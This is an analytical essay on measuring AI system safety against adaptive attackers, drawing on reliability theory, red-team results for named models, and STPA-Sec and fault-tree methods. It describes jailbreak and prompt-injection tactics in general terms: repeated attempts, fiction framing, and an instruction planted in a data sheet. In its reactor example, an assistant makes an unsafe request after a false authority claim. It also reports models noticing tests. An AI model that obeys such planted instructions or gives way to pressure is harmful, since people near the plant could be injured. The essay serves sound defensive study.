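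Ladkin and Littlewood give another example. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its safety job and gives a technician access to its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The operating records do not include that combination, because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If it occurs occasionally in a new plant, the software will fail there despite its excellent record. In a footnote, Ladkin and Littlewood add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continuously.

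### From the average input to the worst one

The failure probability in the test is an average. If π(x) is how often input x occurs in use, and q(x) is the probability that the system fails when it receives x, then

p = sum over all inputs x of π(x) × q(x)

Suppose the chat assistant always gives the poison recipe for one family of phrasings, and ordinary users produce such a phrasing once in a billion conversations. That family adds 0.000000001 to p, and a test of 4,603 ordinary conversations has about five chances in a million of including one of its phrasings. But someone who finds one will get the recipe every time he uses it. The test result was correct for the operational profile π, but he has replaced π with his own. His chance of getting the recipe depends on the largest q(x) among the inputs he can find.

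Developers can't solve this by measuring the attackers' profile instead, because that profile changes. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) observes that attackers abandon methods that no longer look promising and invent others that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined. It concludes that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability calculations use.

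A small test can miss rare failures even when nobody is searching for inputs that cause them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish the worst-query risk, the largest q(x) among the queries a model receives, from the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of those queries produces a failure. If 50,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for chlorine gas, the worst-query risk is 1 in 10,000, but the aggregate risk is above 99%.

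Jones and colleagues estimated q(x) for each test query and used the highest values to predict how high the risk would rise with many more queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for a developer who has run a small test and is about to release a model to millions of people. However, the test queries and the later queries came from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers did not adapt, so the method doesn't account for a user who searches for inputs that cause failures.

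### A thousand attempts

An attacker can also simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.001:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

The number of attempts in the last row equals the number of demands in the test. If an assistant's failure probability is exactly 0.001, someone who makes that many attempts, which a script can do in an afternoon, will almost certainly succeed.

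An attacker who learns from failed attempts needs fewer attempts to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone guessing passwords who never repeats a failed guess. With 1,000 possible passwords, random guessing with repeats succeeds within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time, whereas guessing without repeats always does. The attacker could even sell the list of failed guesses to someone else, who could start from there. Feedback on partly correct guesses helps still more. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations, but if it clicks whenever a digit is right, nobody needs more than 30 tries. A chat assistant gives its user similar feedback when it flatly refuses one wording of a request but answers half of another.

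The formula holds for one request with a fixed p, but p varies between requests. Suppose half of all harmful requests never work and the other half work on average once in 500 attempts. The average p is still 0.001, but after 1,000 attempts at each request, 43% of requests would have worked at least once, instead of 63%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in jailbreaking data from several models. Individual requests followed the formula, but for most of the models the average rose more slowly because some requests almost never worked. An attacker who doesn't mind which harmful answer he gets can still choose from the easier half, where 1,000 attempts at a request succeed at least once 86% of the time.

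Developers can therefore report an attack's success rate after k attempts instead of after one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each request and predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by single attempts can lead developers to focus on the wrong one.

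Predictions much further ahead are less reliable. Feng and colleagues assume that the share of requests still unbroken falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates do not follow such a curve cleanly. The figures from Feng and colleagues, like the others here, come from repeating a given method of attack, so they don't measure what a person would achieve by inventing a new one.

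### Several barriers

Safety engineers often make up for an unreliable component by adding others. The chat assistant might have a filter that checks the user's request, a model trained to refuse, and another filter that checks the answer. Suppose each barrier misses 1 harmful request in 100. If they miss independently, all three miss together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

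But the developer may have trained all three on similar examples of harmful text, in which case a request disguised as a scene from a novel could confuse them all. Suppose an input that gets past the first barrier gets past each later one half the time. Then the probability is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

Each barrier could still miss 1 in 100 when tested on its own, so separate tests would not reveal the difference. The attacker would need about 693,000 independent attempts for an even chance of getting past the first arrangement, but only 277 for the second.

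Experience with ordinary software gives good reason to expect such overlap. Daniels and Tudor recount a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which people separately wrote programs to the same requirements. The programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, a later analysis of the same data estimated that three programs voting on the answer would be five to nine times as reliable as one. Bloomfield and Rushby think that diverse components in general probably make a system considerably safer, but that engineers can't easily say by how much.

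The overlap in that experiment came from inputs that nobody had chosen for difficulty. An adaptive user looks for inputs that all three barriers miss, so even the figure of one half may be too low for such a user. To estimate it properly, a developer should collect inputs that people have used to beat the first barrier and test how many also beat the others.

### One input, many copies

A common-cause failure occurs when a single event disables several components that were supposed to fail separately, such as a flood that reaches both of a plant's backup generators. Plants that run the same program share its systematic faults, but without an attacker they usually meet the triggering conditions at different times, and the first failure gives the others some warning. An attacker can send the same trigger to every plant on the same day.

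Suppose 100 plants use the same assistant, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance this month of a harmful request to change a reactor setting. If the failures are independent, ten plants failing together is so unlikely that nobody would plan for it. If the failures all depend on one sentence in a data sheet that every plant downloads, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 100 plants fail. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases, so an engineer who looks only at that average would miss the risk of all 100 plants failing at once.

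Littlewood and colleagues foresaw this pattern, expecting breaches to cluster because some weaknesses allow many more breaches after the first with little extra effort. A copied input may fail against a language model, because the output varies from one run to the next and the plants may have set up their assistants differently, but whoever copies it can try again. The public chat assistant is more exposed than the plants, since a phrasing that works for one user can reach thousands of others through a single post.

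### Measuring effort

Since time is a poor measure of exposure to attack, Littlewood and colleagues proposed replacing it with effort. A system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it, and a large enough bribe can breach it in a minute. Effort combines an attacker's money, time, skill and experience, including what he learned by practising on a different system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then the security function

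R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. A developer could state, for example, that a skilled chemist with 40 hours and $1,000 would fail to get a poison recipe from the assistant nine times out of ten. That describes the assistant's resistance without a guess about how many such chemists there are. An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach this year must estimate separately how much effort people will spend on attacking it.

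The shape of R is uncertain. Attackers should achieve less in later hours than in earlier ones if they try their best ideas first, but more if they learn from failure. Littlewood and colleagues thought that these two tendencies might cancel out and that experiments should test this. They also asked whether a thousand attackers who spend an hour each are equivalent to one who spends a thousand hours. For the chat assistant they probably are not, because a thousand casual users will mostly try the same few well-known tricks, while one persistent user will get beyond them.

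Some of the same researchers tried to collect the missing data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) covers two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward. Some of this data is easier to collect for language models, because a developer can log every attempt and knows what each one cost. Attackers' skill and the practice they get elsewhere are as hard to measure as they were in the 1990s.

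### Guarantees for every input

A developer could avoid probabilities by proving that no input in a defined set causes a failure. This works well for the reactor. If its temperature sensor can report 4,096 different values, an engineer can check the shutdown function's response to each one, and then it doesn't matter who chooses the value. An engineer can also prove that the fixed limit of 80 °C on the plant assistant's requests blocks every higher number.

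Text is much harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, so nobody can test them all. A mathematical proof can cover a vast set without checking each member, but it needs an exact statement of what it covers. An engineer can define "this request with up to three letters changed" and perhaps prove something about it, but the scene from a novel lies outside that set. "Every way of asking for a poison recipe" would include it, but nobody knows how to define that precisely. The forbidden output is just as hard to define, since a recipe can be incomplete, wrong or spread over several harmless-looking answers. Better proof tools would not solve this problem, because a proof can't begin until these sets are defined.

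Nuclear engineers also face an endless variety of possible events. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers limit this variety by choosing justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, and designing the plant to survive them. The equivalent in security is a design basis threat, which describes the resources and access of the strongest attacker a system must withstand. A plant that can survive the largest wave will also survive smaller ones, but a model that resists a very sophisticated jailbreak may still fail against a simple one. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that, for AI, it may be difficult to list a set of events with adequate coverage.

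### When probability is still useful

None of this makes probability useless against attackers, who have limited time and money. The company that runs the assistant can also restrict their attempts. With p = 0.001 and a limit of 20 attempts, the chance of success falls from 63% to 2%. Detection can do as much without a fixed limit. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker succeeds before that happens with probability

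0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

One success takes 1,000 attempts on average, which costs $20 at two cents per attempt and $1,000 at a dollar. The higher price would deter most pranksters and many honest customers, but perhaps not a determined poisoner.

For these calculations to be reliable, the value of p has to come from people who were trying to succeed and could learn from each response. Ordinary conversations and fixed lists of old jailbreaks represent a different population. The company also needs evidence that its limits apply to people and not just to accounts, because at the 5% detection rate, an attacker who can open 35 accounts again has an even chance of succeeding. Finally, the company has to measure detection on attacks that people tried to disguise, since the attempts most likely to succeed may also be the hardest to notice.

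Practice outside the plant is harder to rule out. Someone who plants a sentence in a supplier's data sheet will usually get few attempts at the plant assistant and may never see how it responds, so a low p would protect the plant quite well. But if he can rent the same model for an evening, he can make a thousand attempts there, where the plant's limits and alarms don't apply, and put only the sentence that worked into the data sheet.

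## How well do current models withstand determined users?

A saboteur might rent a model to practise attacking it. Gray Swan, a security company, has automated this kind of practice with a program called Shade, which learned to write prompt injections by trying them on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Gray Swan then ran Shade against newer versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, reports the results, along with the same models' results against a fixed collection of known attacks.

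### Known attacks and adaptive attackers

The fixed collection comes from public competitions in which contestants wrote prompt injections against leading models. Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models, covering 37 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker wants the model to do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying files or making a payment. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The lowest success rate against another developer's model after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

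Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade for the coding scenarios, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, and Opus 5, another recent Claude model. It shows how often the attacker succeeded at least once with Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection switched off.

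| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | 15 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Shade, graphical interface | 200 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Shade, coding | 200 | 31 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, coding | 200 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The larger number of attempts explains only part of the gap between the first row and the last. When only the attacker changed, on the same 40 coding scenarios, 2.7% of the older Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 91% of the stronger Shade's.

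Anthropic calls the coding test highly permissive because Shade trained on the scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what they are attacking, and they risk detection if they keep trying. This is a fair point about strangers on the internet, but it is less reassuring when the attacker is an employee who knows which documents the plant assistant reads.

In the stronger coding test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack happened when an older model, Opus 4.8, was answering in its place. Anthropic uses a filter to flag requests related to hacking, and Opus 4.8 answers the flagged ones, which were about 64% of the requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. The filter may have diverted the attacks that were most likely to work, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. But customers get both models together,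 and a safeguard against hacking seems to have made prompt injection easier.

The fixed collection of attacks did not reveal this problem. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, failed on it once in 1,653 runs, about as rarely as Fable 5.1. In the stronger coding test, Anthropic's totals imply that Opus 4.8 failed roughly nine times out of ten. The scenarios were different, so the attacker's skill may not account for the whole gap. But an engineer who saw only the fixed test would have concluded that handing requests to Opus 4.8 was harmless. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. It cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

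Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts at Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. Anthropic's September figures for the same models are 4.8% and 6.5%. By then the comparison covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it counted answers from fallback models. The newer attacks probably explain the higher rates. The fallback models are unlikely to be the reason, at least for Fable 5, which did slightly worse when it answered directly.

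In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts at prompt injection had all failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. In a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. By September, coding was the weak spot, although the February figures had made coding look safe and graphical interfaces unsafe. Newer models may well have become better at handling graphical interfaces, but the February result for coding is weak evidence of what a stronger attacker would have achieved.

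### What the extra safeguards add

Anthropic's products also use probes, which inspect the material a model reads and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. With the probes on, the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 57% of attempts to 13%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. The probes would therefore help a great deal against a saboteur who gets one chance to plant a sentence in a data sheet, but hardly at all against one who gets 200 chances.

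A stronger arrangement adds a classifier that blocks the model from taking dangerous actions. Anthropic tested it on a browser assistant, with 10 attempts in each of 110 environments. No attack succeeded, compared with 29 of the 1,100 attempts when all these safeguards were off. This is encouraging, especially because customers can buy the product in this form. However, the testers reused attacks they had developed against Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do after studying the new safeguards.

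None of the adaptive tests closely resembles the plant assistant, which reads documents and requests changes through a software tool. The fixed collection includes tool use, where attacks on Fable 5.1 had a 0.0% success rate after 15 attempts. Given the coding results, a plant owner shouldn't rely heavily on that figure.

### Can experts still find jailbreaks?

The developer of a public chat assistant also has to worry about its own users. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

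The team has continued to succeed against newer models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the team found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. It produced prohibited content for every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, possibly in the same exercise.

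A jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is good evidence that this vulnerability was fixed, but it doesn't measure how many other techniques would work.

So far, outside testers have had less success with Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours on it and sent more than 6,500 requests. In each task, the testers tried to get a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) for a publicly known flaw. They found no universal jailbreak, and Fable 5.1 never produced a complete exploit on its own. A second company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Shade also tried to extract answers to 100 harmful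 questions and 100 dual-use ones, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information for two dual-use questions and no harmful ones.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that Fable 5.1 had only done things its policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a fix. In four of the 11, though, the testers got a working exploit by combining that material with a weaker model's work. The testers therefore succeeded zero times if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone, and four times if it is enough that the user ends up with one.

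Anthropic's definition is reasonable for judging whether its safeguards follow its policy, but the owner of the attacked computer will care more about whether Fable 5.1 made the exploit easier to get. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, but it doesn't report a test of this. It would be more convincing to compare testers who use both Fable 5.1 and a weaker model with testers who use only the weaker model.

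Anthropic also grades jailbreaks by severity, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By this measure, it has seen no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. The jailbreak that led to export controls on Fable 5 evidently did not count as critical, so a model with no known critical jailbreaks may still have safeguards that users can get past.

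### What does a jailbreak cost?

The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is most often measured in hours of expert work, which is close to the measure Littlewood and colleagues wanted in 1993. Even for one model, the time depends on the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team explains that developers have concentrated on guarding against a subset of misuse requests. Outside that subset, the team may need only about 10 minutes. The time also varies by developer, with some companies' latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

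A determined user can take advantage of these differences. If he wants a poison recipe and doesn't care which company's assistant provides it, he only has to get past the safeguards of the most weakly protected model that can provide it. The strongest safeguards on the market protect the public from him only if the less protected models don't know enough to help.

Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in 74 hours. This suggests that finding one would have taken those testers longer, but it is unclear whether they would have needed 75 hours or 7,500. Trajectory Labs and AISI had different skills, tasks and definitions of success, so comparing the 74 hours with AISI's six does not show that Fable 5.1 is at least twelve times as hard to break as OpenAI's chatbot.

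Expert labour costs an attacker more than model usage does. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt that uses 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost eight cents. At that price, 6,500 attempts would cost $520, while 74 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $7,400. An attacker who can automate the expert's work saves most of the expense.

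AISI has already automated some of the work of finding jailbreaks with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique introduced in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developing such a technique may take far longer than six hours, but its developers can then use it repeatedly. Expert hours are therefore a better guide to the effort needed for the first jailbreak than for later ones.

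### Is the cost rising?

Models' resistance to determined users rose sharply in 2025 for the requests that developers protect most carefully. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. UKTN (2025) describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

The evidence for 2026 is more mixed. AISI needed six hours to jailbreak OpenAI's chatbot in May, which is no more than the "several hours" of the previous December, although the models and requests may not be comparable. OpenAI reports clear progress since then on its own jailbreak tests for hacking requests, where GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made sure that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, and ran new automated attacks against it. The refusal rates are useful for comparing the two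 models on the same requests, but they don't measure how many hours a person would need to find a jailbreak that works on Astra.

Anthropic tested whether its newer model resisted attacks better, using an automated attacker that imitates a human tester trying to get help with hacking. The attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model, was told when the safeguards blocked a request, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation. A program checked whether the attack had worked, which is stricter than having another language model judge the text. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, so a newer model isn't always harder to attack, even when its developer is working on the problem.

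### Access, headlines and awareness of tests

Comparisons between companies need particular care. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard classifiers but without its special protection against prompt injection, while other companies' models ran as the public gets them, with or without extra safeguards. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants in recent competitions had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model usually work better on it. This makes the ranking fairer, but the rates then come from attacks written for other models. A determined user of Fable 5.1 would write attacks for that model and would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest.

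Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on. This makes the evaluators' results closer to what customers experience, but they can't easily tell how much protection comes from the model and how much from the classifiers. The tests of Fable 5.1 also don't apply to every customer. Vetted organisations can use the same model under the name Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions on biology and, soon, on hacking. A malicious employee at one of these organisations would have fewer safeguards to get past.

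A developer that runs many tests can choose which result to emphasise. When it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Simula's outside review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. It accepts that Anthropic disclosed the setbacks, but objects that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Both statements can be true, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. The size of an improvement can also vary between tests, as with Fable 5.1, which was far better than Fable 5 on the fixed collection but barely better against the older Shade.

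Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when it was set to reason at length. A relay behaves the same on a test bench as in a plant, but a language model that suspects a test may refuse more readily than it would with a real user, or less readily if it infers that nobody can come to harm. Apollo's percentage does not measure how much this awareness changed the answers, so evaluators cannot use it to correct a jailbreak success rate.

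### A car with learned components

When a learned component controls a machine, a successful attack on it may or may not endanger anyone. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, study this with a simplified self-driving car. The car is always in one of a few states, such as keeping its lane, passing, slowing down or standing still, and learned models help to decide which state comes next. The attacker wants the car to stop. In each state he can choose the car's next action with probability α, and otherwise the car behaves normally. The probability of moving from one state to another is then

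α × (1 if the attacker's chosen action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (the normal probability of that move)

Choi and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate the attacker's best choice in every state. They assume the values of α rather than measure them, so their result doesn't show how easily anyone could stop a real car. It does show that testing components one at a time can miss the main weakness, because the attacker's best choice while the car is keeping its lane can depend on models that the car uses only when it slows down or parks. The attack needed also depends on the car's ordinary programming. A single false obstacle may be enough to stop a car that tends to slow down for obstacles, but stopping one that tends to drive around them takes a more elaborate attack.

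Likewise, for the plant assistant, a 1% chance that a planted sentence leads to a dangerous request means little until engineers know what the reactor is doing at the time, whether the supervisor is likely to approve the request, and whether the shutdown function would still work.

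## Can hazard analysis and threat analysis be done together?

Engineers have devised several methods for tracing accidents and attacks through a system in a single analysis, so that a problem like the supplier's data sheet isn't missed by both the safety and security teams. Some methods start from the harm and work back to its causes, while others start from threats or components and work forward.

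### Working back from a loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. An accident can happen even though every component works, for example when a controller heats a reactor based on a reading from a different tank. Nancy Leveson developed STPA, and in 2013 she and William Young proposed STPA-Sec, which extends it to attacks.

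*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) sets out the steps. Analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what gives each order, what receives it, and what information comes back. For each order, they look for unsafe control actions, which are cases where a missing, wrong or badly timed order would create a hazard. Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe control action.

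Only this last step changes when analysts add security. They consider deliberate causes as well as accidental ones, using guide words such as "tampered feedback". They already know by then that the control action is dangerous, so they can look for a remedy without first identifying an attacker. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) adds that controlling one vulnerability may reduce several threats.

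*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) combines hazard analysis and threat analysis in one method, and also maps the abstract control structure onto real components. In the plant's diagram, a single arrow may show the assistant sending a request to the supervisor. On the component map, that arrow becomes a tablet, a wireless network, a server and an approval app. An analyst can then see that anyone who controls the server could change the request after the assistant has written it.

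### The plant assistant under STPA-Sec

The plant's analysts might start with one loss: chemicals escape from the reactor and injure someone. One hazard that could lead to it is a reactor temperature above the limit for the current batch, which was 80 °C in the earlier example.

In the control structure, the technician gives tasks to the assistant, the assistant sends requests to the supervisor, and the supervisor approves or rejects them. The control system then heats or cools the reactor, and temperature readings go back to the supervisor's screen. The separate shutdown function accepts no commands from any of them. The assistant also reads suppliers' documents, but these have no authority over anyone.

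The assistant's only control action is to request a new setting, which can be unsafe in four ways:

| Problem with the request | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | A technician reports that the reactor is running hot, and the assistant does not request a lower setting |
| It is wrong for the conditions | The assistant requests 95 °C for a batch with a limit of 80 °C |
| It comes at the wrong time | The assistant requests the next batch's setting while the current batch is still in the reactor |
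| It lasts too long | The assistant requests a short temperature rise and never requests a return to normal |

The request for 95 °C could come from an honest error, such as the data sheet that the supplier wrote for a different reactor. The assistant has no information about which batch is in the reactor, so it relies on the document. The supervisor sees a familiar supplier's name beside the number and approves the request.

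A manipulative technician could get the assistant to make the same request. Suppose he is behind schedule and knows that a hotter batch finishes sooner. The assistant refuses to request 95 °C, so he tells it that the engineering department has cleared the temperature for a trial. On his third attempt, it makes the request and adds a tidy justification. If he were a saboteur instead, the unsafe control action would be the same.

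In the third scenario, an outsider adds an instruction to the data sheet telling the assistant to request 95 °C and describe this as a routine correction. The technician never notices the instruction. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes prompt injection as a failure of authority, in which a system can no longer determine which instructions it should obey. Using STPA-Sec, analysts can picture this as the document controlling the assistant, although the control diagram has no arrow between them.

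All three scenarios arise partly because neither the assistant nor the supervisor's approval screen has the limit for the current batch. A program that compared each request with the batch record would stop all three. But if the next batch may safely run at 100 °C, the limit has to change with the record, so the analysts must also ask who can edit that record, by mistake or on purpose.

The scenarios differ in what the supervisor can trust. After an honest error, a summary of the assistant's reasons may reveal the mistake. In the other two cases, the technician or the outsider has influenced that summary, so the supervisor also needs to see the conversation and the original document. The analysts can work this out without knowing who wrote the sentence or why.

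### Working forward from threats and components

*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015), by contrast, starts with the hazard analysis that carmakers already do under ISO 26262 and combines it with STRIDE. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.

*Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) describes five steps. Engineers first classify the accidental hazards and set a safety goal for each. They list the threats using STRIDE, then score each one for the resources and know-how it requires and for how critical its effects would be. These scores determine a security level. Finally, they send threats with a criticality above 2 to the safety engineers, because these threats may violate a safety goal.

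That last step would have helped with the data sheet. Altering a file takes few resources, and an overheated reactor would score high on criticality, so the safety engineers would learn of the threat. The manipulative technician is harder to find with the checklist. He uses his own account and tampers with nothing, so at best he fits "elevation of privilege". The score for know-how can also go out of date as soon as somebody publishes the trick.

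FMVEA extends failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each component of a system could fail, what would follow and how serious that would be. *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) explains that FMVEA adds vulnerabilities to this list and ranks them along with the failures. For a deliberate cause, the analyst also records the threat agent, the person or group who might exploit the vulnerability. The plant assistant's entry for "requests too high a temperature" could therefore list a misread document as one cause and a planted instruction as another, with an outsider as the threat agent.

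*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) classes SAHARA and FMVEA as component-based methods, and the STPA family as system-based methods that pay more attention to interactions. If the plant's analysts examine each component separately, they may tolerate wrong requests because a supervisor checks them, and tolerate a hurried supervisor because requests are usually right. Component-based analysis is also manageable for a relay, which can stick open or closed, but unwieldy for a language model, which can write any number of wrong sentences. The analysts can limit the list of failures to wrong requests, since only a request can change the reactor's temperature.

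### One tree for accidents and attacks

The plant's owner cannot work out from any of this how often to expect an accident. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about one method based on STPA, which treats safety as a question of control rather than of how likely the system is to break down. To estimate likelihood, safety engineers often use a fault tree. They put the accident at the top and break it down into the events that lead to it, joined by an AND gate if all of them must happen or an OR gate if any one is enough. Security engineers draw attack trees in the same way, with the attacker's goal at the top.

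A combined tree contains both kinds of event. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, trace the quantitative version to Fovino, Masera and De Cian, who used it in 2009 to study how deliberate acts interact with random failures. Later researchers added countermeasures. For the request for 95 °C, a small tree looks like this:

```
Reactor overheats and does not shut down (AND)
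├── Assistant requests too high a temperature (OR)
│   ├── A. Honest error
│   ├── B. Manipulative technician
│   └── C. Poisoned document
├── D. Supervisor approves the request
└── E. Shutdown function fails
```

Suppose honest errors lead to two such requests a year, the supervisor approves one in ten, and the shutdown function fails on 0.002 of demands. Then honest errors cause the accident at a rate of

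2 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0004 per year, or once in 2,500 years

Before the plant had an assistant, the reactor already overheated once a year, which used up the whole tolerable frequency of 0.002 accidents per year. The assistant adds 0.2 overheatings a year and raises the accident frequency to 0.0024 per year. To get back within the limit, the company has to prevent the errors that cause the extra overheatings, improve the supervisor's checking, or reduce the shutdown function's failure probability to about 0.0017.

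This calculation uses only leaves A, D and E. The other two are much harder to fill in:

| Leaf | Possible source of a number | How far engineers can defend it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Honest error | Counts of past errors in documents and requests | Well, while the model and the documents stay much the same |
| B. Manipulative technician | Tests in which skilled people try to manipulate the assistant | They can defend a success rate for a given effort, but not how often anyone will try |
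| C. Poisoned document | Tests with planted instructions | As for B, and the attacker may have practised elsewhere |
| D. Supervisor approves | Trials that mix faulty requests with normal ones | Well for honest errors, poorly for requests that someone wrote to persuade |
| E. Shutdown function fails | Component data and test records | Well for random hardware faults, by convention for software, and not at all after tampering |

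An engineer could leave B and C without a frequency and calculate the probability of an accident if an attempt gets through. With the figures above, a dangerous request leads to an accident with probability 0.1 × 0.002, or 1 in 5,000. But this assumes that approval and shutdown don't depend on who caused the request. A technician may know that the shutdown function is off for maintenance on Thursday and choose that day. If he has also got the assistant to write an explanation that convinces the supervisor nine times out of ten, the probability of an accident is 0.9 × 1, which is 4,500 times as high.

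Johnson and Kelly identify the difficulty of modeling dependence between events as the main weakness of combined trees. Analysts may misidentify attack paths as a result. More elaborate mathematics can represent this dependence. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) proposes copulas for connected and automated vehicles. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one, with a chosen degree of dependence between them. *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* uses Bayesian networks, in which the probability of one event can depend on whether another has happened.

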